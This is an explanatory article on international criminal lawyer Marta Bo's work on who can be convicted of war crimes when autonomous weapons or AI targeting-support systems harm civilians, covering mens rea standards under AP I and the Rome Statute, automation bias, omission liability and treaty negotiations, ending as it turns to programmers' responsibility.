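# Marta Bo on criminal responsibility for war crimes involving autonomous weapons

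## Marta Bo and the law of war crimes

Marta Bo is an international criminal lawyer who studies war crimes involving autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence. She mainly asks whom a court can convict, if anyone, when an unlawful attack on civilians results from a weapon that selects its own targets or from software that selects targets for a human to approve. A prosecutor in a war crimes case must prove what the accused did and their state of mind, and both are harder to prove when part of the decision was automated.

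Before she studied autonomous weapons, Bo worked at the International Criminal Court (ICC) and at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *Dr Marta Bo LL.M*, her profile at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. The profile also lists a 2015 doctorate from the University of Genoa on human rights violations in the arrest and prosecution of pirates. She then spent four years at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, until July 2022, on a project about lethal autonomous weapons and war crimes. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law, led the project, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded it. Gaeta and Bo write in their *Introduction* to the special journal issue they edited at the project's close that Bo was a research associate throughout. In a 2018 post for the project, Bo asked how "human control" over a weapon translates into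 mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires.

Bo now works at the Asser Institute as a senior researcher and holds an associate post at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At Asser she was also an associate researcher on DILEMA, a project led by Berenice Boutin that ran from September 2020 to December 2024. The Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)* lists among the project's aims ensuring that technology meant to assist a decision does not replace human judgement. Bo's latest work has also moved from weapons towards software that assists decisions. In July 2026 the Asser Institute (2026) reported that she had spoken at a UN meeting about responsibility for war crimes when armies use such software, and that she and Jonathan Kwik were preparing a toolkit for judging whether a military AI system is legally acceptable.

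For most of those years, the part of the question about autonomous weapons was hypothetical. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. He also describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The evidence for the earlier attack is thin. Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, traces it to the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who described a single test in mid-2024. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, looked for prosecutions over war crimes involving autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems and found none.

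### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People choose to launch it and may set the area, the hours and the kind of object it should look for, but the weapon selects the specific target, such as a particular vehicle.

No treaty defines autonomous weapons. Gaeta and Bo cite a count of at least twelve competing definitions, but they concluded that their project did not need one, because a lawyer asking about responsibility needs to know only whether a weapon's autonomy makes responsibility harder to assign. States have since come closer to agreement. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a description that covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with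 loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this leaves the limits of the weapon unclear. Because the description depends on what components are capable of and requires only that they operate together, a sensor or an analysis program that might contribute to a strike could count as part of the weapon.

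An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision. Bo's examples include the Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza. She points out that, until force is used, such software works much like an autonomous weapon system (AWS). Both compare incoming data with a stored target profile and produce a match. A person then approves or rejects the AI-DSS's match, whereas an AWS attacks without that step. A military could therefore turn an AI-DSS into an AWS by removing the approval step.

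That step still matters a lot to a criminal lawyer. When a person using an AI-DSS approves a particular target, a prosecutor can ask what that person knew. With an AWS, the last human decision may come hours before there is any particular target. The advantage of an AI-DSS shrinks if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. Gaeta and Bo cite this tendency, known as automation bias, as a reason decision support also raises concerns about responsibility.

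### Breaches of the law and war crimes

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main text on attacks in wars between states is *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (AP I). Three of the protocol's duties recur throughout Bo's work.

The basic rule is distinction, which requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objects. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. The rule also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction, for example because the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

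Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that causes more civilian harm than anyone could have foreseen may still have been lawful.

Under the principle of precaution, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This last rule raises a practical problem for an AWS, because following it requires someone who is watching and can call the weapon back.

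A breach of these duties makes the state responsible, and the state may owe compensation under AP I, but this does not mean that anyone has committed a crime. Only serious violations are war crimes. *Definition of War Crimes*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), illustrates the threshold with an example from the Yugoslavia tribunal, in which a soldier who takes a loaf of bread from a civilian in occupied territory breaks the law of war without committing a war crime. The treaties also list the violations they treat as criminal, and the AP I list does not include failure to take precautions. A planner who skips the check on a target has broken the rule on precautions, but whether the planner has also committed a crime depends on what the attack then hit and on the planner's state of mind.

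Lawyers disagree about whether every mistaken attack on civilians breaks IHL. Abhimanyu Jain, another member of the Geneva project, argues that an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake does not. Gaeta and Bo are not fully convinced. They read the ban on attacking civilians as having no exception for mistakes, so a mistaken attack is unlawful even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Bo's subject depends partly on that reading, because if Jain is right, many of the cases that trouble her involve no unlawful act for anyone to answer for.

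### What a conviction needs

A crime consists of an actus reus and a mens rea. The actus reus is the conduct, together with the resulting harm if the definition of the crime includes one. In that case, the prosecutor must also prove that the conduct caused the harm. The mens rea is the accused's state of mind. Criminal lawyers arrange states of mind on a scale, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about where on that scale criminal responsibility begins.

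Suppose a roofer throws old slates down into a narrow lane and one hits a passer-by. The most serious case is direct intent, where the roofer saw an enemy below and threw the slate to hit them. In another case, the roofer only wanted to clear the roof, but the lane was packed for market day and the roofer knew that a slate was virtually certain to hit somebody. Many legal systems treat this as intent too.

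On a quiet afternoon, the roofer might instead realise that somebody may walk past, accept that possibility, and throw. Lawyers trained in continental Europe call this dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing that harm may result and accepting it. Recklessness, a similar concept in common law, is the conscious disregard of a substantial risk. It does not require accepting the harm, so a roofer who knows the danger but throws hoping that the lane is empty is reckless. Courts often do not distinguish between the two, and the ICRC uses them as equivalents. Finally, a roofer who never thought about the lane, though a careful person would have looked, is negligent.

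This scale has two important breaks, one between knowing that harm will come and knowing that it may, and the other between the roofer who noticed the risk and the one who did not. A commander who launches an AWS against enemy tanks, knowing that it sometimes mistakes other vehicles for tanks, falls between the two breaks. Like the roofer on the quiet afternoon, the commander knows that harm may come, but not that it will. It is not obvious that the two main treaties treat this position alike.

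### Attacking civilians under the two treaties

Article 85(3) of AP I lists "grave breaches", which the Protocol classes as war crimes. One is "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC reports that international courts have taken wilful conduct in war crimes to include intention and recklessness, although the exact requirement varies by crime. On that reading, the roofer who accepts the risk acts wilfully. Launching an indiscriminate attack is also a grave breach under Article 85(3), but only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm.

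The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, words the crime differently. Article 8(2)(b)(i) covers "intentionally directing attacks" against the civilian population or against individual civilians who are not taking direct part in hostilities. The Case Matrix Network's online legal reference service lists the elements of this crime, which include that the perpetrator directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the perpetrator intended civilians to be its object. The crime does not require a death. According to the ICRC, the drafters of the court's detailed definitions decided that launching the attack was enough, even if the weapon then failed and missed. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges, by contrast, required proof of death, serious injury or a result of similar gravity, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

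The roofer example shows how the Rome Statute and AP I differ on harm and state of mind. A roofer who aims a slate at an enemy and misses has done enough to meet the Rome Statute's formula but not AP I's. If he merely accepts that a slate might hit somebody, and it does, he has probably acted "wilfully", as AP I requires, but may well not have acted "intentionally", as the Rome Statute requires. The Rome Statute therefore requires the prosecutor to prove less about harm, and the court need not determine what caused a particular death, but the statute looks considerably stricter on state of mind.

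Article 30 of the Statute strengthens that impression. Unless some other provision applies, a conviction requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends conduct by meaning to engage in it, and intends a consequence by meaning to cause it or by being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur. Because the article says "will", it seems to cover only direct intent and virtual certainty. Where states wanted a lower standard, they wrote one. A military commander, for example, can be liable for crimes by troops that the commander "should have known" about, which is the language of negligence. The Statute also requires judges to construe definitions strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Courts and scholars still disagree about how far these rules allow the conviction of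 people who take risks with civilian lives, and Bo's argument about commanders starts from that disagreement.

The Statute's other offences do not obviously fill this gap. The Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes disproportionate attacks a crime, but the attacker must know that the attack will cause "clearly excessive" harm. That offence also applies only in wars between states, so in a civil war a prosecutor can charge the crime of attacking civilians but has no equivalent charge for a disproportionate attack.

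### The responsibility gap

Under these rules, there may be nobody to convict when an AWS carries out an attack that looks from the outside like a war crime. For example, a commander might send an AWS that has done well in tests along a road to destroy enemy tanks. It classifies a school bus as an armoured vehicle and destroys it, killing the children inside. The commander wanted to hit tanks and believed the weapon would find them, and so neither intended to attack civilians nor knew that an attack on civilians would follow. The programmers finished their work years earlier with no particular attack in mind. The weapon cannot stand trial, because the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

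Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, or an accountability gap. Crootof (2016) gave an early statement of it in *War Torts*: an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly, and existing international law would then hold no one criminally liable. Bo emphasizes control, describing the gap as the difficulty of attributing war crimes to individuals who have little or no control over a weapon with some autonomy in choosing targets. Both are discussing criminal responsibility. The state that fielded the weapon may still be responsible under international law, which can lead to compensation but not imprisonment.

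The law professor Kevin Jon Heller objects that the gap in criminal responsibility is not new. A normally reliable cruise missile will sooner or later malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier may fire at a civilian vehicle that he honestly believes is a tank. Nobody calls it a scandal that no one is convicted in those cases, and Heller would worry about autonomous weapons only if they made the existing gap larger. The comparison is fair for an unforeseen failure, but it is weaker when the commander had been told that the weapon sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank and launched it anyway.

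## Launching an attack on a machine's identification of the target

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), published in the Journal of International Criminal Justice, is Bo's main article on the state of mind a conviction requires. It focuses on defendants such as a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank. It discusses both semi-autonomous weapons and attacks in which AI helps a person choose the target. Bo argues that the war crime of attacking civilians should cover some people who knowingly risk killing them, but she concludes that even this wider crime would not apply to most people who rely on machines to find targets.

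### Indiscriminate attacks without a crime of their own

Unless someone deliberately programs an AWS to target civilians, an AWS that attacks them has usually made an error, and the person who launched it meant to attack something else. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo therefore expects these errors to breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks more often than the ban on attacking civilians directly. She adds that an error is not automatically a breach. A weapon that strikes one wrong vehicle in ten thousand is not obviously indiscriminate, but one that cannot tell a truck from a bus probably is. In 2025 Bo asked whether an error rate of 50 per cent would make an AWS inherently indiscriminate, or whether it would take 70 per cent, and she found wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

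Bo classes AP I's offence of launching an "indiscriminate attack" as a crime of disproportionate attack, so neither treaty has a crime that covers an attacker who simply fails to direct a weapon at a military target. Courts have instead applied the crime of attacking civilians to such cases. The Yugoslavia tribunal did so in the trials of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer, and Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The ICC did so in its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander.

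Bo thinks indiscriminate attacks fit poorly within the crime of attacking civilians, because they involve a "lack of targeting", while the crime is about choosing civilians as the target. Van der Wilt (2021) points out in *Towards a Better Understanding of the Concept of 'Indiscriminate Attack'* that the label "indiscriminate" also covers people of very different guilt, from those who maliciously want to kill civilians to those who callously disregard their lives. Van der Wilt considers the concept too imprecise for deciding whether an individual is guilty of a crime.

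ICC judges have dealt with the mismatch partly through the rules of evidence. According to Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, they have treated an attack's indiscriminate character as evidence that the accused meant to target civilians, provided the accused at least knew that civilians were in the area. This reasoning suits a militia that fires into an inhabited village much better than it suits a commander who loads the profile of an enemy tank into an AWS and sends it down a road that civilians also use, because that commander has left good evidence of wanting to hit tanks. The prosecutor can then rely only on the commander's willingness to risk hitting civilians.

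### How the courts have treated risk

Under AP I, the prosecutor has some case law to rely on. In 2003 the judges who tried Galić took their definition of "wilfully" from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol. It includes a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but excludes ordinary negligence. The appeal judges kept this definition in 2006. In its 2013 judgment on the Bosnian Croat leader Jadranko Prlić, in a passage the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the tribunal regarded it as settled that intent includes dolus eventualis but not negligence.

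The ICC has interpreted the intent requirement more narrowly. In 2008, in the case against the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, its pre-trial judges held that the perpetrator must intend to make civilians the object of the attack, in addition to meeting the general requirement of intent and knowledge. The offence therefore "first and foremost" covers direct intent. A year later, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, another pre-trial chamber interpreted the general requirement as demanding near certainty and ruled out dolus eventualis. Bo cites the 2014 trial judgment against Katanga for the court's current interpretation of "intentionally". She writes that this interpretation excludes recklessness and that opinion is divided on dolus eventualis.

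In the SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write that a user who foresaw that an attack with an AWS might be indiscriminate, and went ahead anyway, might be guilty of a war crime under AP I but not under the Rome Statute.

The Rome Statute's text leaves a little room for a wider reading. Article 30 applies unless another provision sets its own standard, and lawyers dispute whether the word "intentionally" in the crime of attacking civilians does so. If it does, a court could in principle read the word to include dolus eventualis. However, the International Criminal Court's own list of elements is an obstacle to that reading because it specifies an intention to target civilians.

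### Bo's case for including risk-taking

Bo favours the wider reading because she thinks it describes the wrong more accurately. Someone who orders an AI-supported attack often starts a process with several possible outcomes, including hitting civilians. A person who knows this and accepts it deserves blame for that acceptance, which a law limited to people who aim at civilians would not cover. The Asser Institute's (2021) summary of the article presents the proposal as a way to expand the possibilities for prosecution, since the existing crimes are crimes of intent.

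In 2025, Bo still expected the law to move in this direction. Courts would then ask how far the user could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm. But she also asked whether courts would "misplace responsibility on operators" for taking known and unjustifiable risks. That worry applies to her own proposal, because a crime of risk-taking most easily applies to the person closest to the strike, who may have had little say in how the system works.

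### An illustration: one identification in ten is wrong

Suppose an operator works with an AI-DSS that marks a vehicle as an enemy supply truck. At that morning's briefing, an officer said that one in ten of the system's identifications is wrong, and that most of the wrong ones are civilian vehicles. The operator approves the strike. The vehicle turns out to be a van carrying a family, and the missile kills them all.

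The verdict depends on what the operator was thinking:

| The operator's state of mind | AP I ("wilfully") | Rome Statute ("intentionally") |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the family (direct intent) | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain that the van was civilian | Guilty | Probably guilty, though some scholars require a purpose to hit civilians |
| Thought the van might be civilian and accepted that (dolus eventualis) | Guilty, on the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading | Probably not guilty today, but guilty on Bo's reading |
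| Knew the risk and hoped the system was right (recklessness) | Probably guilty, if the risk was unjustifiable | Not guilty today, but possibly guilty on Bo's reading |
| Never thought about the risk (negligence at most) | Not guilty | Not guilty |

An operator who had the briefing in mind belongs in the third or fourth row. A one-in-ten chance is far from virtual certainty, so the Rome Statute as the ICC now reads it would probably not apply. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Coco, citing Jain (2021), argues that the real responsibility gap in the ICC system concerns people like this operator, who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful.

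If an operator approves fifty strikes and each identification has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. The operator can then be virtually certain that some strike will hit the wrong vehicle, but far from certain that any particular strike will. To use this, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court to treat the fifty strikes as a single attack. The defence would reply that the operator made fifty separate decisions, each probably right.

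The line between the third and fourth rows also matters for Bo's proposal, because dolus eventualis and recklessness do not always cover the same people. German courts, for example, do not find dolus eventualis where the accused trusted that the harm would not happen. An operator who thought "nine out of ten is good, this is surely a truck" might therefore not be guilty of a crime that requires dolus eventualis, but could still be reckless.

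For recklessness, the court must also decide whether the risk was justifiable. A one-in-ten risk of error is easier to justify when the aim is to stop a truck taking rockets to a nearby launch site than when it is to destroy a load of blankets. It is also unclear whether a known error rate of one in ten counts as the kind of doubt in which AP I presumes a person to be a civilian. The figure may also mislead the operator because, as Bo points out, developers measure accuracy on a sample of data, and the result may not hold in new circumstances. A system that is wrong one time in ten on a test range could be wrong far more often in a town where farmers drive old army trucks.

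### When the operator never notices the risk

In a different version of the case, the briefing took place weeks ago. Since then the operator has approved two hundred identifications, and every one that anybody checked was correct. The screen shows a red box around the van, and the operator has eight more vehicles to decide on. The operator approves the strike without thinking of the possibility of an error.

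This operator belongs in the last row of the table. The operator did not intend to hit civilians and was not aware of a risk that they could have accepted or disregarded. Negligence is not enough for this crime under either treaty, so the operator could not be convicted under either, even on Bo's wider reading of the Rome Statute.

Bo thinks this is closer to the usual case. The 2021 article concludes that in most scenarios of human-machine teaming even dolus eventualis would not be enough, because autonomy changes the "cognitive environment" in which people make decisions. She had already raised the problem in a paper for the 2019 We Robot conference, where she asked whether complex weapons and automation bias alter a soldier's awareness of risk. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), she wrote that automated processes between a person's action and its result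 inevitably make that result harder to foresee. Bo and colleagues later described how this might happen in practice. Users may trust the machine too much and monitor it too little, the interface may be complicated, and the design may hide how the system reached its output.

The psychological evidence for over-trust is fairly strong, although most of what Coco reviews comes from aviation. In the experiments, people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, but worse when it made a mistake, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots over-trusted systems for detecting engine fires even after being told that the systems could fail. Over-trust affects experts as well as novices, and it increases with workload and the machine's reliability. A better AWS should make fewer errors, but its operator may also be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

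Coco's main military example is from 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile battery wrongly identified a British military aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they accepted its identification and shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. Coco asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. Under the Rome Statute, the operators' mistake would probably have defeated the charge, because they would not have known that they were attacking civilians. An honest mistake is enough even if it is unreasonable, though judges may doubt that anyone really held a very unreasonable belief.

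This evidence only partly supports Bo's conclusion. The experiments show that people rely too much on machines, but people who do so may still know that the machine can be wrong, as the pilots had been told. Coco notes that automation bias can be conscious or unconscious, and criminal law treats the two differently. An operator who thinks "it could be wrong, but it usually isn't" has noticed the risk. ICC judges may also infer knowledge from the circumstances, and the record of a briefing is useful evidence of it. Bo has also described speed and opacity as making some operators more prone to taking risks, which would move cases up the table. Her claim about "most" scenarios is therefore a prediction about what prosecutors will be able to prove, and no trial has yet tested it.

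### Honest mistakes and the text of the Statute

Some lawyers think the law already goes too far in punishing risk. In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, the retired US Army lawyer Brian Cox (2021) uses the example of the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Human Rights Watch had written to the US defence secretary that people who recklessly violate the laws of war are responsible for war crimes. Cox replies that if recklessness were generally enough for a war crime, many accidents would count as some of the most serious violations of international law, and any capable state could prosecute them.

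Cox also calls the *Galić* line of cases irreparably flawed and traces its treatment of recklessness to the ICRC's commentary. The ICRC's later study of customary law (the rules that bind states through their general practice) cites "international case-law" for the view that war crimes can be committed recklessly, but the only judgment it gives in support concerns a prison camp. Cox accepts that recklessness is enough for some war crimes in limited conditions, but not as a general rule.

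He was writing about war crimes in general, not about Bo or autonomous weapons. His criticism weakens the claim that risk-taking is already criminal under AP I, but it does less damage to her reason for wanting a wider reading of the Rome Statute, which rests on what the attacker did wrong. The Statute's text is a greater obstacle to that reading. Given the rule of strict construction, a judge who agreed with Bo about what the attacker did wrong could still decide that only states may change the definition.

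The concern about honest mistakes is easier to answer. On Coco's analysis, an honest belief that the machine had identified the target correctly normally defeats recklessness as well as intent. Under Bo's proposal, the Patriot crew would therefore not be convicted if they had no doubts, but people who fired despite their doubts could be. Soldiers have some doubt about many attacks, however, so liability would depend almost entirely on which risks count as unjustifiable. Until states agree on tolerable error rates, an operator who has been told of the one-in-ten error rate cannot be sure whether approving the strike is a crime.

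### Offences of negligence

If over-trust prevents people from noticing a risk, they cannot be convicted of a crime that requires awareness of it. Coco therefore suggests that lawmakers consider a crime of negligence for people who use automated or autonomous weapons, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Sentences for these crimes could be lower than for intentional ones. Coco hopes that the threat of punishment would also make operators more careful. Some early studies found less automation bias when people had to answer for their decisions, although other researchers dispute the effect.

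In the changed version of the example, a court applying a negligence standard would ask whether a reasonable operator would have remembered the briefing and looked again at the van. Coco thinks that an operator affected by automation bias could fail this test. Bo and colleagues are less confident and warn that the bias can also make negligence harder to prove. The two positions are closer than they seem. If the van was plainly visible, an operator who did not look is easy to blame. If the screen showed only a red box, and almost any trained person would have trusted it, the operator may have met the standard of a reasonable person and the fault lies with whoever designed or bought the system.

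In *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, the Croatian criminal lawyer Igor Vuletić (2025) proposes a new offence that would cover those people too, called "Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems". It would apply to individuals and entities responsible for the design, deployment or operational control of "fully AI weapons" if their negligence causes unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. He asks states to adopt this offence, or a comparable one, in their national criminal laws. A prosecutor could then charge a manufacturer as well as a soldier, even if no one had been harmed.

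Vuletić's offence is wider than Bo's proposal because it applies even if the accused did not notice the risk and no attack on civilians took place. It may be narrower in the technology it covers. The operator in the example was approving targets recommended by software, which may not count as a "fully AI weapon", whereas Bo's article expressly includes AI support for targeting decisions. Her proposal needs only a change in how judges interpret an existing crime, while his needs legislation in many countries.

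Bo and colleagues report that some states already criminalise certain war crimes committed by negligence, while others leave careless targeting to disciplinary or administrative measures. Coco acknowledges that lowering the mental element may conflict with the principle that people should be punished only for their own fault. A negligence offence would also need a standard for what a careful user knows. Bo and colleagues do not expect every soldier to understand how the system works internally. They report a suggestion that a new weapon's manual should draw on its legal review and tell users when they may lawfully use it. A court could then treat use outside those conditions as evidence of what the user intended or knew.

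## Failing to stop the weapon, and programming it

Some of the people responsible for an AWS never decide to attack anything. In her 2022 post on responsibility gaps, Bo imagines an AWS that is programmed to hit military targets such as tanks but instead targets a bus full of civilians, and its operator does nothing. Someone else may have launched the weapon in good faith hours earlier. Bo asks whether the operator has committed a war crime by failing to stop it.

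In 2020 Bo wrote that the most likely problem is a soldier who recklessly or carelessly fails to stop an AWS, rather than one who uses it to kill civilians on purpose. She relied on a report by SIPRI and the ICRC, which concluded that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. A supervisor can approve or veto a target, override the system, abort the task or switch the weapon off.

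### Treating a failure to act as an attack

The treaties define these war crimes as acts. AP I refers to "making" civilians the object of attack and the Rome Statute to "directing" an attack, and an operator who merely fails to stop a weapon has not obviously done either. (Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, addresses the prior question of whose act the strike is.) Failing to take precautions is not a crime under either treaty, so a prosecutor needs another basis for holding the operator responsible.

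Bo's solution is commission by omission, which means committing a crime by failing to prevent it despite having a legal duty and the ability to do so. The Asser Institute (2023) compares this to watching someone drown whom you could easily have saved. The comparison fits a lifeguard better than a passer-by, because in most legal systems a stranger who walks on is not guilty of homicide. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo applies the doctrine to both treaties.

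The doctrine works only where the law treats omissions like acts. Most national systems do so when the accused had a duty to act. Article 86 of AP I also requires states to repress grave breaches that "result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Bo reads this as treating acts and omissions equally for grave breaches, including attacks on civilians. But the article is addressed to states, so if a country's criminal law had no rule on omissions, its constitution would determine whether prosecutors could rely on Article 86 directly.

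The Rome Statute is less helpful because it has no general rule on omissions. The negotiators deleted a draft provision, and scholars disagree about whether the court can convict someone for an omission without such a rule. Knut Dörmann, who wrote a commentary on the court's war crimes, thinks that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if the failure is evidence of an intent to attack civilians. On that view, the prosecutor in the bus case still has to prove that the operator meant civilians to be hit.

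Commission by omission also seems to apply only to crimes that require a result, such as the death of the swimmer. The AP I offence meets this condition. The Rome Statute offence requires no result, which usually helps the prosecutor but is an obstacle here. In a footnote to a later chapter, Bo mentions a possible solution: treating the attack itself as the result. The operator would then have failed to prevent an attack, whether or not anyone died.

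### The duty to step in and the ability to do so

The duty comes from the rules on precaution in Article 57 of AP I. The obligation to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may exclude someone who only monitors the weapon. The obligation to suspend an unlawful attack is more useful to a prosecutor, because lawyers interpret it as also covering those who carry out the attack. Bo concedes that monitoring an AWS may differ from carrying out an attack, but she thinks the rule still matters for supervisors.

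Lawyers also dispute whether IHL binds individual soldiers directly. Bo considers this dispute less important than it seems, because most states have put the duties of precaution into their military manuals, laws or rules of engagement, which bind soldiers. Criminal lawyers in some countries would call the supervisor of an AWS a "guarantor", someone with a duty to control a danger that comes from other people or from things, in this case the weapon.

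Whether the operator was able to act depends on the facts. If the video feed shows the bus forty seconds before impact and the abort button works, the operator has both the duty and the ability to stop the attack. If the bus appears two seconds before impact, or enemy jamming has cut the link, the operator can do nothing and is not guilty on Bo's test. Formal authority over the weapon makes no difference. Bo quotes Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, for whom what matters is having "the practical possibility to take precautions" and knowing the risks. Swarms make the problem worse because, as Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, their operators cannot control them as a whole and can only change how the members react to each other or to their surroundings.

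The prosecutor must also show that pressing the button would have saved the passengers, and prove the same mens rea as for launching an attack. An operator who suspected the target was a bus and let the weapon continue could therefore be guilty under AP I but probably not under the Rome Statute. An operator who never looked at the screen would be guilty under neither treaty.

Even so, focusing on the omission can help a prosecutor. When the commander launched the weapon, there was no bus to know about, but by the time the operator failed to act, a bus was on the screen, so the court can ask what the operator knew about it. Bo wrote in 2020 that proving mens rea and causation is "less cumbersome" for omissions than for actions followed by an automated process. That is plausible if the operator saw the bus, but the doctrine makes no difference if the operator never looked at the screen.

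### Why Bo does not start from command responsibility

Command responsibility might cover the careless supervisor, since the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by their troops that they "should have known" about. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a person's control over an AWS resembles a commander's control over soldiers, because the person can withdraw the weapon, replace it or limit where it operates. Bo does not start from command responsibility, because courts have so far applied it only to commanders of human subordinates.

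Spadaro, who worked on the Geneva project for six months, develops the objection. She replies that people can withdraw or replace any weapon, but this does not make a missile a subordinate. A commander must also punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and no one can discipline a drone or put it on trial. Her main objection is that the subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the mens rea for one. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a commander may still be liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro thinks the comparison fails because such excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never form the required state of mind.

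Spadaro has the better argument about current law. She accepts that command responsibility still applies where a human operator commits a crime and the operator's superior fails to prevent or punish it. Bo's approach could therefore make the doctrine more useful, because if the operator who let the weapon hit the bus is guilty by omission, a court can then consider whether the operator's commander is also responsible.

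### A treaty duty of human control

Nobody can be guilty of failing to do the impossible, so if an army buys a weapon without an abort button, the people supervising it can't be prosecuted for failing to stop it. Bo therefore wants a treaty that obliges states to ensure meaningful human control, which means that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to remain responsible for what it does. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had already included such an obligation in their proposed treaty, which would also ban some autonomous weapons.

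Bo's contribution is to connect the obligation to individual criminal responsibility. States would write it into their military law and rules of engagement as specific duties for individuals. They would have to decide who holds each duty, given the weapon, the stage of its use and the number of people involved, and make sure those people can perform it. In the bus case, a particular officer might have a duty to watch the feed, and the state would have to provide the feed, a working abort button and enough time to use it.

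One objection is that such a treaty would create scapegoats. An army could put a corporal in front of twenty video feeds, assign them a legal duty to stop every unlawful strike, and prosecute the corporal when they failed to stop one. Spadaro similarly argues that operators who could not intervene, or could not understand how the weapon worked, are not blameworthy, and that punishing them would undermine the moral legitimacy of international criminal law.

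Bo answers that omission liability is fair only if the person had a clear duty to act and could actually affect what the weapon did. Under that test, a corporal who could not follow twenty feeds should be acquitted. This is a good answer in principle, but a court would need evidence about workload, delays and the design of the controls, and the army would hold most of it. It is also unclear what counts as ability. An operator who has grown complacent after a hundred correct strikes may be able to press the button but no longer able to notice that it needs pressing. Bo acknowledged in 2022 that ability raises a complex set of issues for AWS.

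States have not yet agreed to any such duty. They negotiate mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the November conference that was to decide on the mandate, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

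The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces two compatible accounts of it. In one, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others opposed. In the other, from the Swiss foreign ministry, states agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. The failure to agree on a ban matters less for Bo's proposal, which is about control. A text that did not bind states would not create the duty she wants, but states could still write one into their own military law.

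### The Uber death in Tempe

The programmer is even further from the strike than the supervisor. Bo begins *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) with a road accident that involved both roles. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a mobile device.

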